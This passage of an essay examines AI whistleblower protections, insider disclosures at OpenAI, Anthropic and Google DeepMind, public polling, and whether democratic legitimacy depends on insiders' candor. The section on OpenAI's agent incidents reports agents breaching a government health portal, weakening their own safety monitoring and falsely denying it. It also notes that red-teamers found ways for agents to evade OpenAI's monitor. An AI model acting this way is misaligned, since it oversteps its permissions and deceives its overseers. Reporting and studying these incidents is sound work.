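Late amendments narrowed the group that SB 53 protects, as Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. A researcher like Coxon, who is probably outside that group, could still rely on California's general whistleblower law to report a breach of SB 53, but would have much less protection when reporting a danger that was legal. The final RAISE Act contains no whistleblower section, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The omission matters less than it seems because New York, unlike most states, protects private employees who report dangers as well as crimes.

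Federal law has no general protection for private employees who report a danger that is legal. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which remains a bill. It would protect current and former employees and contractors of any company, whatever their job, who report AI dangers to regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress or their own managers. An employee who faced retaliation could win reinstatement and double back pay, and no contract could waive these rights. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical terms as an amendment to the annual defence bill, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*.

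Sayidali and colleagues prefer the federal bill to SB 53 because it would let an employee report a danger without showing that the danger threatened more than 50 people or $1 billion in property. That is an advantage, but their comparison leaves out SB 53's protection for reporting any breach of the Act, which Marta would probably use.

In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill but object to its wording on dangers. It protects an employee who reports a "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, so she would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company had handled it badly. No comparable federal law requires both. Marta's manager could say that he considered her result and judged the test unreliable, and a court might take years to decide whether that was an appropriate response. The bill also covers violations of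 federal law but not state law, so it would not by itself protect Marta for reporting a breach of SB 53. It leaves out outside evaluators who test a model under an agreement with the developer but do not work for it.

Gitau and colleagues also doubt that the remedies would be enough. They cite a median pay for Anthropic engineers of about $557,000 a year, 44–57% of it in equity. If a court did not count the equity, double back pay would come to roughly what the engineer would have earned anyway. An employee on a work visa might lose the right to stay in the country long before winning a case.

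Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill protects an employee who tells the public. Insiders asked for that right in a 2024 open letter, and AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* lists both measures among those the letter influenced. Senator Coons's office (2025) argued for the federal bill by saying that technology companies know far more about their products' dangers than regulators, researchers and the public do. The bill would narrow that gap for regulators, but for the public only if regulators passed the information on.

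Gitau and colleagues would protect public disclosure if official channels had failed or would be futile, or if the danger was serious and imminent, but not if the information was classified. They call this unprecedented in the United States, though federal employees already have similar protection. In 2003 Robert MacLean, an air marshal, told a reporter that the government was withdrawing marshals from overnight flights to save money, and lost his job. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the Whistleblower Protection Act covered his disclosure. Congress could give similar protection to the staff of AI companies.

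The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive already protects some people who go public about breaches of EU law, and it has covered the AI Act since August 2026. They are protected if officials have failed to act within the time allowed, usually three months, or if they reasonably believe that the breach poses an imminent or manifest danger to the public. If Marta worked in Paris and her company was breaking the AI Act, she could probably take her result to a newspaper before the release and keep her job. In San Francisco she would have to rely on the attorney general to act within three weeks.

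## What AI insiders have disclosed and how the public responded

In San Francisco, Marta would risk her job by taking her test result to a newspaper. Since 2024, real insiders have spoken publicly with little more protection than she would have, and some gave up a lot of money to do it. Few revealed anything like her result, and most told the public what they believed about the danger or what their employers had made them sign.

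### OpenAI's exit terms and the "Right to Warn" letter

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper exposed in Vox the threat that Saunders recalls. Departing OpenAI employees would lose equity they had already earned unless they signed a promise never to criticise the company or disclose the promise itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign and expected to lose about 85% of his family's net worth.

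Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he had not known about the clause and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not hold them to the promise. In July 2024 Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish admitted that some of its severance agreements had contained similar clauses, and said the company would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

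These clauses did harm even if no former employee had anything terrible to disclose. When former employees don't criticize a company, outsiders take that as a mild sign that things are all right. Once outsiders learn that the company was buying silence, they can't tell whether former employees are quiet because they are satisfied or because they are afraid.

On 4 June 2024 thirteen people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), an open letter asking for the freedom to speak. They wrote that companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems but have only weak obligations to share some of it with governments, and none to share it with civil society. Eleven of the signatories were current or former OpenAI staff, and the four who still worked there signed anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the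 only current employee of any company to sign by name.

The signatories asked companies not to use contracts to stop criticism about risk, and to support a culture in which staff could raise concerns openly as long as they protected trade secrets. They also wanted staff to have a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and asked companies not to retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed. The signatories accepted that employees should use the anonymous process first once it existed, but thought employees should be free to go straight to the public until then. This is more permissive than De George's rule about exhausting internal channels.

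OpenAI responded that it already had an anonymous hotline and a safety committee. But both were inside the company, and the signatories had complained that they could voice their concerns only to the companies that might be failing to deal with them.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon's post of 8 September 2026 reached far more people. Hopkins (2026) reported in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* that it had 104 million views by the next day, though X counts a view each time a post appears on someone's screen, so fewer people than that read it. Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He had been at Anthropic for four months, according to Solender, and gave up his equity when he left.

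Coxon's main claim was about what his colleagues believed, and he disclosed no test results or secret plans. Some of those colleagues promptly confirmed the claim. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction and that it could happen "in the next few years". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger went further, replying that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, presumably for controlling systems much more capable than people.

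The missing plan was probably the most useful disclosure that week. Outsiders can do little with an estimate of the odds of extinction except believe or reject it, but a legislator can ask a company to produce its plan and, if it has none, ask why it is still training larger models.

It is less clear how many of "the people building AI" share Coxon's fears. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, by a team at Responsible AI UK, sorted the written answers of nearly 4,000 AI researchers about what worried them. Most were not preoccupied with apocalyptic scenarios. Malicious use, the first concern listed, came up in 10.6% of the answers. These results suggest that Coxon's post doesn't describe the whole field. They don't refute him, because few of those researchers can have worked at a frontier developer, and someone who thinks extinction is 5% likely may still mention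 fraud when asked about AI's problems.

### The response in Congress and New York

Lawmakers reacted more widely than they had to earlier warnings from staff at the two companies, including some who rarely take a forceful part in debates about AI, according to Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026). Dozens called for action. Most were Democrats, but Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress. Representative Ted Lieu promoted his bipartisan bill to make developers build in a "kill switch" that lets a person shut an AI system down. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

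Coxon did not cause all of this activity. Senator Ted Cruz pointed to legislation on catastrophic risks that he was writing with the majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Thune had told Reuters in July that he had been working on it "for quite a while".

Little came of the rest before the November elections. Solender reported that the House had four more days in session before a six-week recess, and that Speaker Mike Johnson planned a vote on a narrow bill about data centers, the buildings that house AI companies' computers. PBS News' *Trump pushes back as AI leaders fuel calls* (2026) reports that President Trump rejected calls for more oversight, and PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) describes how the industry's warnings met political intransigence in Washington. Sanders and Casar introduced their bill in September, according to Reason's *Bernie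 Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), but it has not become law.

Some members wanted to respond without learning much about AI. The senior Democrat on one committee told Solender, "I think he's wrong," and said that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The lawmaker supported a select committee because it would be "a waste" to have committee staff learn extensively about AI when the new panel could do that work. Legislatures often divide work this way, but it lets members be alarmed or dismissive without having examined the evidence.

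New York's city council got the companies to attend a hearing. Its speaker, Julie Menin, invited Coxon to testify on 5 October, and Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, were also expected. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them. Meta had already agreed. SpaceX's AI unit did not reply, so the council subpoenaed it. Anthropic chose to send the head of the team that tests its models for dangerous capabilities. Menin also proposed giving whistleblowers a share of any fines that resulted from their reports.

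### "For too long the industry lied"

On 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quotes his argument that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time to work on aligning AI's goals with people's. Altman and other rivals backed his call. The next day Amodei told CBS News that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*).

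Amodei also said that governments and citizens had to intervene, according to the Spanish news agency EFE's *El director de Anthropic afirma que "la industria mintió"* (2026). The Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻 gives a fuller summary in *Anthropic CEO：AI行业太久没有告诉公众真相* ("Anthropic CEO: The AI industry has gone too long without telling the public the truth"). In it, Amodei accuses others in the industry of hiding the danger and describing only the benefits. He adds that a few technology giants must not decide how to prevent a disaster, and that voters and the general public need a say.

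Taken literally, the charge is hard to reconcile with the record. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and Fortune (2025) reported Amodei describing AI as an eventual existential threat ten months before the interview. Companies that deny a danger do not usually sign statements about it. A charge of misleading emphasis is more plausible. If a company signs one sentence about extinction and then advertises a helpful assistant for three years, most customers will remember the advertising. That may still be a failure of candor as defined here, because it leaves people with a false picture.

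"The industry" also includes Anthropic. An accusation of lying helps the public most when it identifies who made which false statement, because people can then check it and decide whom to stop believing. Without those details, it mainly encourages them to distrust everyone, including the accuser.

Some critics saw a financial motive. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, argue that the real reason for a slowdown could be how fast Anthropic and OpenAI are spending their investors' money. A company in that position might well like its competitors to agree to spend less, so the details of any slowdown that chief executives propose are worth examining. But a financial motive is a poor explanation of Coxon, who gave up his equity, or of Hubinger, whose estimate was awkward for an employer preparing to sell shares. Anthropic's own filing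 for that sale warned that AI may pose "existential risks to humanity", according to a headline in The Straits Times. Companies are usually careful about what they put in such filings because investors can sue if they are misleading. Securities law also encourages such warnings, which makes it harder to sustain Moreno's charge that Amodei was inducing panic.

### OpenAI's agent incidents

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases in which its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, misbehaved. Most dated from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026), so the public typically heard about them several months after they happened.

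In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". These judgments are compatible, because officials could not check whether the effects were minor, or close the security hole, until somebody told them.

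If OpenAI knew about the breach in June, it kept quiet for about three months, when Europe's code of practice would normally allow five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. If it found out only in September, its monitoring had missed an agent breaking into a government system. There is some evidence that its monitoring was weak. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, 2026) reports that two researchers, from the evaluation group METR and from Redwood Research, tested the system OpenAI used to watch its internal agents and found several ways for an agent to avoid it. They also found that when testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI says it now monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

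On 20 October OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. According to ABC News in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI said that this might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. This was a good example of candor, because OpenAI told people what had happened, gave its best guess at the cause and said how unsure it was.

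OpenAI deserves more credit for the list than it would for silence, but it decided what to include. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the 19 cases are nearly all of them or a small part. The break-in at Hugging Face became public because Hugging Face announced it, which is at least one reason to doubt that OpenAI would always have come forward on its own.

### The three dismissals at OpenAI

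In early October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. On 8 October they published a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, each of them describes the conduct that they think led to the dismissals.

Korbak had been the technical contact for METR while it investigated the Hugging Face incident. In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), he says that OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that he replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been arranging commitments between companies to keep models' reasoning readable. He says he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She asked IT staff to remove her access, but opened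 a sensitive message by mistake before they did. She says she reported this within minutes. All three deny leaking a story about new AI designs to The Information, a technology news site.

In a statement the next day, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". ABC News notes that the company gave no further specifics.

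The accounts conflict mainly over whether the rules were clear. The researchers wrote that the investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was making up its policies as it went along. Both sides could be partly right if a general rule about sensitive information existed but nobody had worked out how it applied to an outside evaluator. OpenAI may also have evidence that it can't publish without exposing the information it wants to protect. But it could have said which rule each person broke, and outsiders can't judge the case without knowing that.

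The dismissals' effect on the employees who stayed may matter more to the public than who was right. Korbak and colleagues wrote that when conduct that was normal last month becomes grounds for dismissal, everyone has to guess what is allowed. If ten employees know about a danger and the dismissals cut each one's chance of speaking up from 20% to 10%, the chance that nobody speaks up rises from about 11% to about 35%. The dismissals could have this effect even if OpenAI did not intend it.

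The letter also contained a warning about the technology, which most coverage treated as secondary. Developers rely on reading the text in which a model works through a problem, partly to catch it planning something it should not do. Korbak and colleagues say that this is getting harder with frontier models, and that Korbak had been investigating why this happened with OpenAI's recent Astra models. They quote a colleague's public description of such monitoring as "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction". They asked companies not to weaken this monitoring while they still depend on it. They also asked OpenAI to keep Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's.

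They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR. METR's report on the gaps in OpenAI's monitoring still came out on 22 October, two weeks after the letter. But the researchers had done the testing months earlier, so the report is weak evidence about how much access OpenAI will give evaluators in future.

### Google DeepMind's lifetime clauses

In November it emerged that Google DeepMind's contracts barred staff from disparaging the company even after they left. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, drawing on a Washington Post report, says staff had petitioned their managers to remove the clause. Google replied that it had always encouraged open dialogue about safety and did not plan to enforce the clause against people who had left. The company had begun removing the clause from new contracts but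 had not changed the old ones.

One employee told the Post, "If it's not enforceable, then the reason is to basically intimidate people." The clause does have that effect, though whoever drafted the contract may not have intended it, since companies often copy old clauses without much thought. Someone deciding whether to speak has to consider what a future manager might do, so a spokesperson's statement is less reassuring than an amended contract. If Google has no use for the clause, it would lose almost nothing by cancelling it.

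The clause has not silenced everybody. Nanda gave his estimate of the odds of extinction while working at Google. But an employee can say that AI in general might kill everyone without disparaging any company, while a claim that Google's tests are careless would plainly count as criticism. Outsiders can't learn how Google runs its tests from general estimates of the risk, so the clause discourages the kind of disclosure that only insiders can make.

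### How many insiders stay silent

On 26 October Tech.co published an article headlined "Study: 82% of AI Workers Stay Quiet on Safety". *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) attributes the figure to Movchan Agency, a private firm that published the results on its blog. Of the people who explained their silence, 42% cited fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% cited fear of losing equity.

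The headline overstates what the survey measured. The question covered concerns about "safety, capability, or accuracy", so a programmer who kept quiet about a chatbot's wrong answers counts the same as one who kept quiet about a virus. It also asked about silence in an internal meeting, so a worker who said nothing there but emailed the board that evening would still be part of the 82%. And "AI workers" could include anyone who builds software on top of an existing model, but the insiders who matter for catastrophic risk work at a few companies.

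The sample is a bigger worry. An agency's blog survey tends to attract people with a grievance about the subject. Suppose only half of AI workers had ever kept quiet, but those people were five times as likely to answer. The survey would then report that 2.5 ÷ 3, or 83%, had kept quiet. One possible sign of this bias is that 72% of respondents said they would support a pause on AI capability, a good deal higher than in the survey of AI researchers that Sandle reported, where more than half wanted to slow or stop frontier development. Readers should know how many people answered, where they worked and how the agency found them before treating 82% as an estimate. The survey is reasonable evidence that some people keep quiet out of fear for their careers, but not that four out of five researchers at frontier developers are hiding something.

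AIWI, a nonprofit that campaigns for protections for AI employees, has designed a more careful survey. Coventry University's ethics board approved it, the organisers do not record IP addresses, and respondents do not have to name their employer. This anonymity should make frightened people more willing to answer honestly, but it also makes it harder to confirm that respondents work where the survey assumes they do. AIWI also has an interest in showing that employees need protection.

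### What people say they want

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports on a national poll run in September 2026 by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. The poll found that 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Only about half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China, which is Trump's main reason for opposing a slowdown.

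CBS News polled Americans in the weeks after Coxon's post. Its report, *Will AI harm humans?*, found that they wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and that they were optimistic about its scientific benefits but worried about jobs. Altman has said that AI's benefits warrant accepting some risks, according to another headline in The Straits Times. Many of these respondents might agree with him in principle, but they seem to disagree about how much risk to accept.

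Most people already felt this way, so these results can't simply be credited to Coxon and his colleagues. In the spring of 2025 Gallup asked 3,128 American adults to choose between keeping rules for AI safety, even if that slowed development, and developing AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9% chose faster development. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, commissioned a survey of 2,000 adults from 29 September to 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. In the institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 64% thought that superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe and controllable. Only 5% favoured the present course of fast and largely unregulated development. The institute has an interest in the answer, but Gallup's result points the same way.

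None of these polls can show what changed in September 2026, because each asked a different question. The 64% that appears in two of them is a coincidence. The closest thing to a long series is from the Pew Research Center, which asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. The share who were mainly concerned rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in August 2023, then was 51% in August 2024 and 50% in June 2025. The big rise came in the months after ChatGPT's launch, when millions of people first used such a system. The figure hardly moved between August 2023 and August 2024, when the news about OpenAI's exit terms and the "Right to Warn" letter came out.

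*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), NORC's summary of the 2026 poll, reports that protecting American workers ranks alongside keeping AI under human control. A truck driver in Minnesota told Ortutay and Sanders that his main fear was a line of self-driving trucks on the motorway near his home. He may well think AI is moving too fast, but for reasons that have little to do with the odds of extinction. *What's scaring people about AI?* by Travis M., on a 2025 study from the website Clearer Thinking, gives a similar impression. It reports that 55% of American participants were highly concerned about AI's effects on society. Of 16 worries, misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest. The data date from October 2025, almost a year before Coxon resigned (Travis M., *Study Report*).

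People also vote on AI for reasons other than catastrophic risk. In November 2026 Americans voted on 41 local measures about data centers and sided against the industry in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Opponents of the data centers complained about electricity bills, water and air pollution. Voters who block a data center for those reasons may slow AI development slightly, but they haven't voted on whether to accept a risk of extinction.

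### Whether information brings alarm or understanding

The polls measure how worried people are, not how much they know. An informed person could say roughly how likely experts think a catastrophe is, how much they disagree, and what kind of evidence they rely on. The Future of Life Institute's pollsters described the public's knowledge of AI in 2025 as "broad, but not deep". In Pew's 2025 survey, 47% of adults said they had heard a lot about AI, up 21 points since 2022, but that is weak evidence that they understand it.

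In three experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi randomly assigned people to read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its present harms, such as bias, or about its benefits. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports that the catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern. These results are evidence against the common objection that warnings about extinction distract people from existing problems.

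The study is much weaker evidence about informed consent. A headline about human extinction would probably raise concern whether or not its claim was accurate, so a rise in concern doesn't show that readers understood anything. The participants also answered soon after reading, whereas Coxon's readers had weeks of argument afterwards, including from people who thought he was wrong.

A longer discussion can have the opposite effect. In 2023, Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss how chatbots should behave. They read briefing materials, talked in small groups and questioned experts. Afterwards, a larger share in all four countries thought AI had a positive effect. Meta sponsored the project, and participants discussed chatbots rather than extinction, so the result is not evidence of what people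 would conclude about catastrophic risk. It does suggest that time and balanced information don't necessarily make people more frightened.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that those least familiar with safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Only about a fifth had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives a system reasons to gather resources and avoid being shut down. Learning about safety research may make people more worried, but people who already fear AI also have more reason to read about its dangers.

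Reading and debate do not always lead people to agree, either. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), half worried about AI and half sceptical. They spent eight weeks reading each other's arguments and debating them. Both groups came to understand the other side far better than an ordinary voter could, but neither moved much. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was about 20%, and the sceptics' was about 0.1%.

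If informed experts can stay that far apart, we cannot judge from the public's level of fear whether insiders have informed it well. A better test would be to ask people what AI researchers believe and compare their answers with the surveys. Someone who had read only Coxon's post might guess that nearly all researchers expect a disaster, while someone who had seen only advertising might guess that none do. Pollsters could ask this before and after each major disclosure to distinguish people who had learned something from people who had only become frightened.

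## Whether democratic legitimacy depends on insiders' candor

Voters can't approve a risk they have never heard about, so better information about AI might matter to democracy even if it barely changed public opinion. This makes it plausible that democratic legitimacy depends on insiders' candor, but the claim is vague about what has to be legitimate and how much damage a lack of candor does.

### Companies and governments

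Governments give people orders, and political philosophers ask what entitles them to. A bakery doesn't need democratic legitimacy, because it can't order people to do anything and those who dislike its bread can ignore it. *Democratic Authority and State Secrecy* stresses that political authority is "content-independent", meaning that a legitimate law binds people because of where it comes from, even if they think it is mistaken. People have no such duty to accept a company's decision to train a model.

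But people can't ignore the company either, because the state protects it. If someone who believed Hubinger's estimate cut the power to a data center, the police would arrest him. In effect the state makes people put up with the risk, and it owes a justification to those who object. Its permission is mostly tacit. Congress has never passed a law authorizing companies to try to build superintelligence, but its members have now seen a bill to ban it and have left the companies free to continue. Their inaction was hardly a decision before they had heard about the danger.

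A frontier developer resembles a government in one way, because its decisions affect everybody. Wong reports that liberal theorists generally think institutions and their decisions are legitimate only if they can be justified to the people they govern or affect. On a broad reading, this standard applies to OpenAI. A company could hardly hold a worldwide vote on its decisions, though, so in practice its legitimacy depends on whether governments have properly allowed what it does.

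### Silence, lies and a close vote

Suppose the House of Representatives votes 218 to 212 against a bill that would require a license before the release of any frontier model. Marta's company has kept her result secret. If members had known about it, four opponents would have changed sides and the bill would have passed 216 to 214. In one version, nobody asked the company about its tests and it said nothing. In another, its chief executive testified that none of its models could help a novice make a virus.

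People who think legitimacy depends on candor could mean that candor is necessary, so the vote has no legitimacy in both versions. They could mean that a lack of candor lowers legitimacy without always removing it. Or they could mean that only deception removes it, so the vote is still legitimate if the company merely kept quiet. Which view is right depends on what makes a vote legitimate.

Thomas Christiano thinks democracy is legitimate because it publicly treats people as equals. People disagree about what to do, so each gets an equal say, and each can see that no one else has more. If the company stayed silent and out of politics, the vote passes this test fairly well, since the voters were all equally ignorant. But if it lobbied against the bill while hiding the result, it had an advantage that nobody else could see or counter. Lying to Congress is worse, because the liar uses other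 people's votes to get what he wants.

David Estlund objects to theories that base democratic authority on fairness alone, because a coin toss is fair too. He thinks a democratic decision has authority because the procedure tends to do better than chance, especially at avoiding disasters such as war and famine, and because people with very different reasonable views can accept that it does. A good procedure can still err, as a jury can, without its decision losing authority. So one hidden test result would not deprive a vote of its authority. If companies routinely hid their worst results, however, Congress might do worse than a coin toss on AI, and its decisions about AI would then lose their authority even if it remained reliable on other subjects.

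The comparison with juries suggests a remedy for a single hidden result. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors violate a defendant's rights if they withhold favorable evidence that matters to the verdict, whether or not they acted in bad faith. Pozen (2010) points out in *Deep Secrecy* that this applies even if the defendant could not have known the evidence existed. The verdict stands until a court sets it aside, and then the defendant can have a new trial. The House vote could work the same way. The bill's defeat would stand for the moment, but citizens would have a strong claim to a second vote, and the company could not cite the first as permission. Citizens would have this claim even if the company had only kept quiet, because disclosing the result would have changed the outcome of the vote.

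Other theorists care more about reasons than about outcomes. John Rawls held that citizens should justify their use of political power to one another with reasons that others could reasonably accept. Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson want officials to give such reasons in public, where citizens can challenge them. Members who voted against the license may have argued that no existing model was dangerous. The company knew this was false, so the public debate rested on a false premise, whether the company lied or said nothing, although a lie makes the mistake harder to correct.

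Rawls also thought that citizens deciding fundamental questions should rely on common sense and uncontroversial scientific conclusions. Marta's result might qualify once someone had repeated the test, but an engineer's estimate of the odds of extinction would not. Still, nobody disputes that some people building AI believe such estimates, and voters can take that into account.

Immanuel Kant proposed a test for secrets of this sort. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains, he thought an action that affects other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it could not be made public. A company could announce that it withholds methods of breaking encryption, but it could not announce that it hides any result that might lead Congress to regulate it, because the announcement would bring on the regulation. The Encyclopedia warns against applying the test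 too literally, because a police raid on the mafia can be just even though publishing its date in advance would ruin it. But the police can openly defend a general practice of raiding without notice, and it is hard to think of an openly defensible practice that would cover what Marta's manager did.

Robert Dahl's criteria for a democratic process include "enlightened understanding", which means that citizens should have adequate and equal opportunities, within the time available, to work out which choice is best for them. Dahl did not think any real country fully met his criteria, so on his view a lack of candor makes a decision less democratic without making it worthless. The criterion requires only opportunities, so citizens have a complaint if the company kept them from reading about Marta's result, but not if they could have read about it and chose not to.

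Republican theorists such as Philip Pettit, from whose tradition Douglas and colleagues take the idea of domination, would judge the company's silence most harshly. They think a power that people cannot control makes them unfree even if it treats them well. People cannot contest a decision they don't know about, so on this view silence is nearly as bad as lying. But candor alone is not enough. *The Right to AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) uses Sherry Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation, which runs from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. Arnstein put informing people on one of the lower rungs and called it tokenism. Not everyone needs to know everything, though, as long as an inspector or committee that answers to the public knows enough and can act.

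None of these theorists would let a company that lied to Congress rely on the resulting vote, and most would say its silence would also weaken the vote's legitimacy. But if any lack of candor removed all of a decision's authority, hardly any government would have authority over anything. The best version of the claim is that a lack of candor lowers legitimacy, and lowers it most when the missing facts would have changed the decision.

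On any of these views, it also doesn't matter who supplies the facts. If a government inspector could run Marta's test, Congress would not need to hear from her or her manager. Legitimacy depends on insiders today largely because there are few such inspectors, and those who exist may not know what to look for until an insider tells them.

### Deep and shallow secrets

The sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele distinguished deep secrets from shallow ones in 1988. When a boss holds a closed meeting about an employee's work, the discussion is a shallow secret if the employee knows only that the meeting took place, and a deep one if the employee has no idea that it did. Gutmann and Thompson applied the distinction to governments. Citizens can demand to see what officials are hiding if they know that something is hidden, but otherwise they depend entirely on the officials to disclose it.

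Pozen treats a secret's depth as a matter of degree. It depends on how many people know, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and when they learn it. Marta's result is very deep, since only a handful of people in one company know it. If she told a regulator in confidence, it would become shallower even though the public still knew nothing, because an official with different loyalties could now object. In Pozen's own example, the CIA plans to assassinate a foreign prime minister. Telling a few lawyers at the Justice Department might be enough to stop the plot, since their job is to enforce the law.

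The reports that developers send to California under SB 53 are a fairly shallow secret. Residents can't read them, but anyone can learn from the statute that they exist and ask the legislature to make them public. OpenAI's exit terms were a deep secret, because departing staff had to promise to keep the agreement itself confidential. The weaknesses in cryptography were a deep secret from the public until 2 December 2026, when officials announced that they existed without saying what they were.

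To judge whether a secret is deep, we should describe it specifically enough that people who heard the description would know what to ask. Pozen points out that almost no secret counts as deep if we describe it broadly enough. Everyone knew that the president was trying to defeat terrorists, but that did not alert them to every method he used. Similarly, a developer might answer that the danger of AI is no secret because the company's chief executive discusses it on television, but people who know that AI "could be dangerous" have no reason to ask whether a particular model learned last month to guide a novice through making a virus.

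A secret's depth matters to legitimacy because the best democratic defense of secrecy works only for shallow secrets. Voters cannot approve a secret operation in advance without ruining it, but Pozen explains that they can approve rules that let officials keep certain kinds of secrets, and can judge afterwards how officials used those rules. He doubts that this defense covers deep secrets. Officials have no good way to find out whether the public would have agreed to one, and people who authorized secrets that nobody could learn about or check would be giving up self-rule.

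This defense is weaker still for the risk of extinction. Citizens can punish a government at the next election for a disastrous spying operation, but nobody would be left to hold a review after an extinction. Later review is one of the things that usually make secrecy acceptable, so even a shallow secret about extinction risk would need independent review before the danger arrives.

Companies also have a selfish reason to make their secrets shallower. Pozen suspects that deep secrets are more likely to leak, because an insider who objects to one has few people to complain to other than a journalist. He cites Thomas Tamm, the Justice Department lawyer who exposed the Bush administration's secret surveillance program by calling *The New York Times*.

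### The Trinity test

The United States has let a few people judge privately whether an atomic test might end the world. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) traces the fear to a 1942 meeting in Berkeley, where the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might start a fusion reaction in the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the scientists, reported this to his superior, Arthur Compton. Compton later recalled thinking that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk bringing down "the final curtain on mankind".

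Further calculations convinced Teller and the others that the reaction could not sustain itself. Hans Bethe, who found unjustified assumptions in Teller's work, said in 1982, "I didn't believe it from the first minute" (Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*). The army exploded the first bomb in the Trinity test of July 1945.

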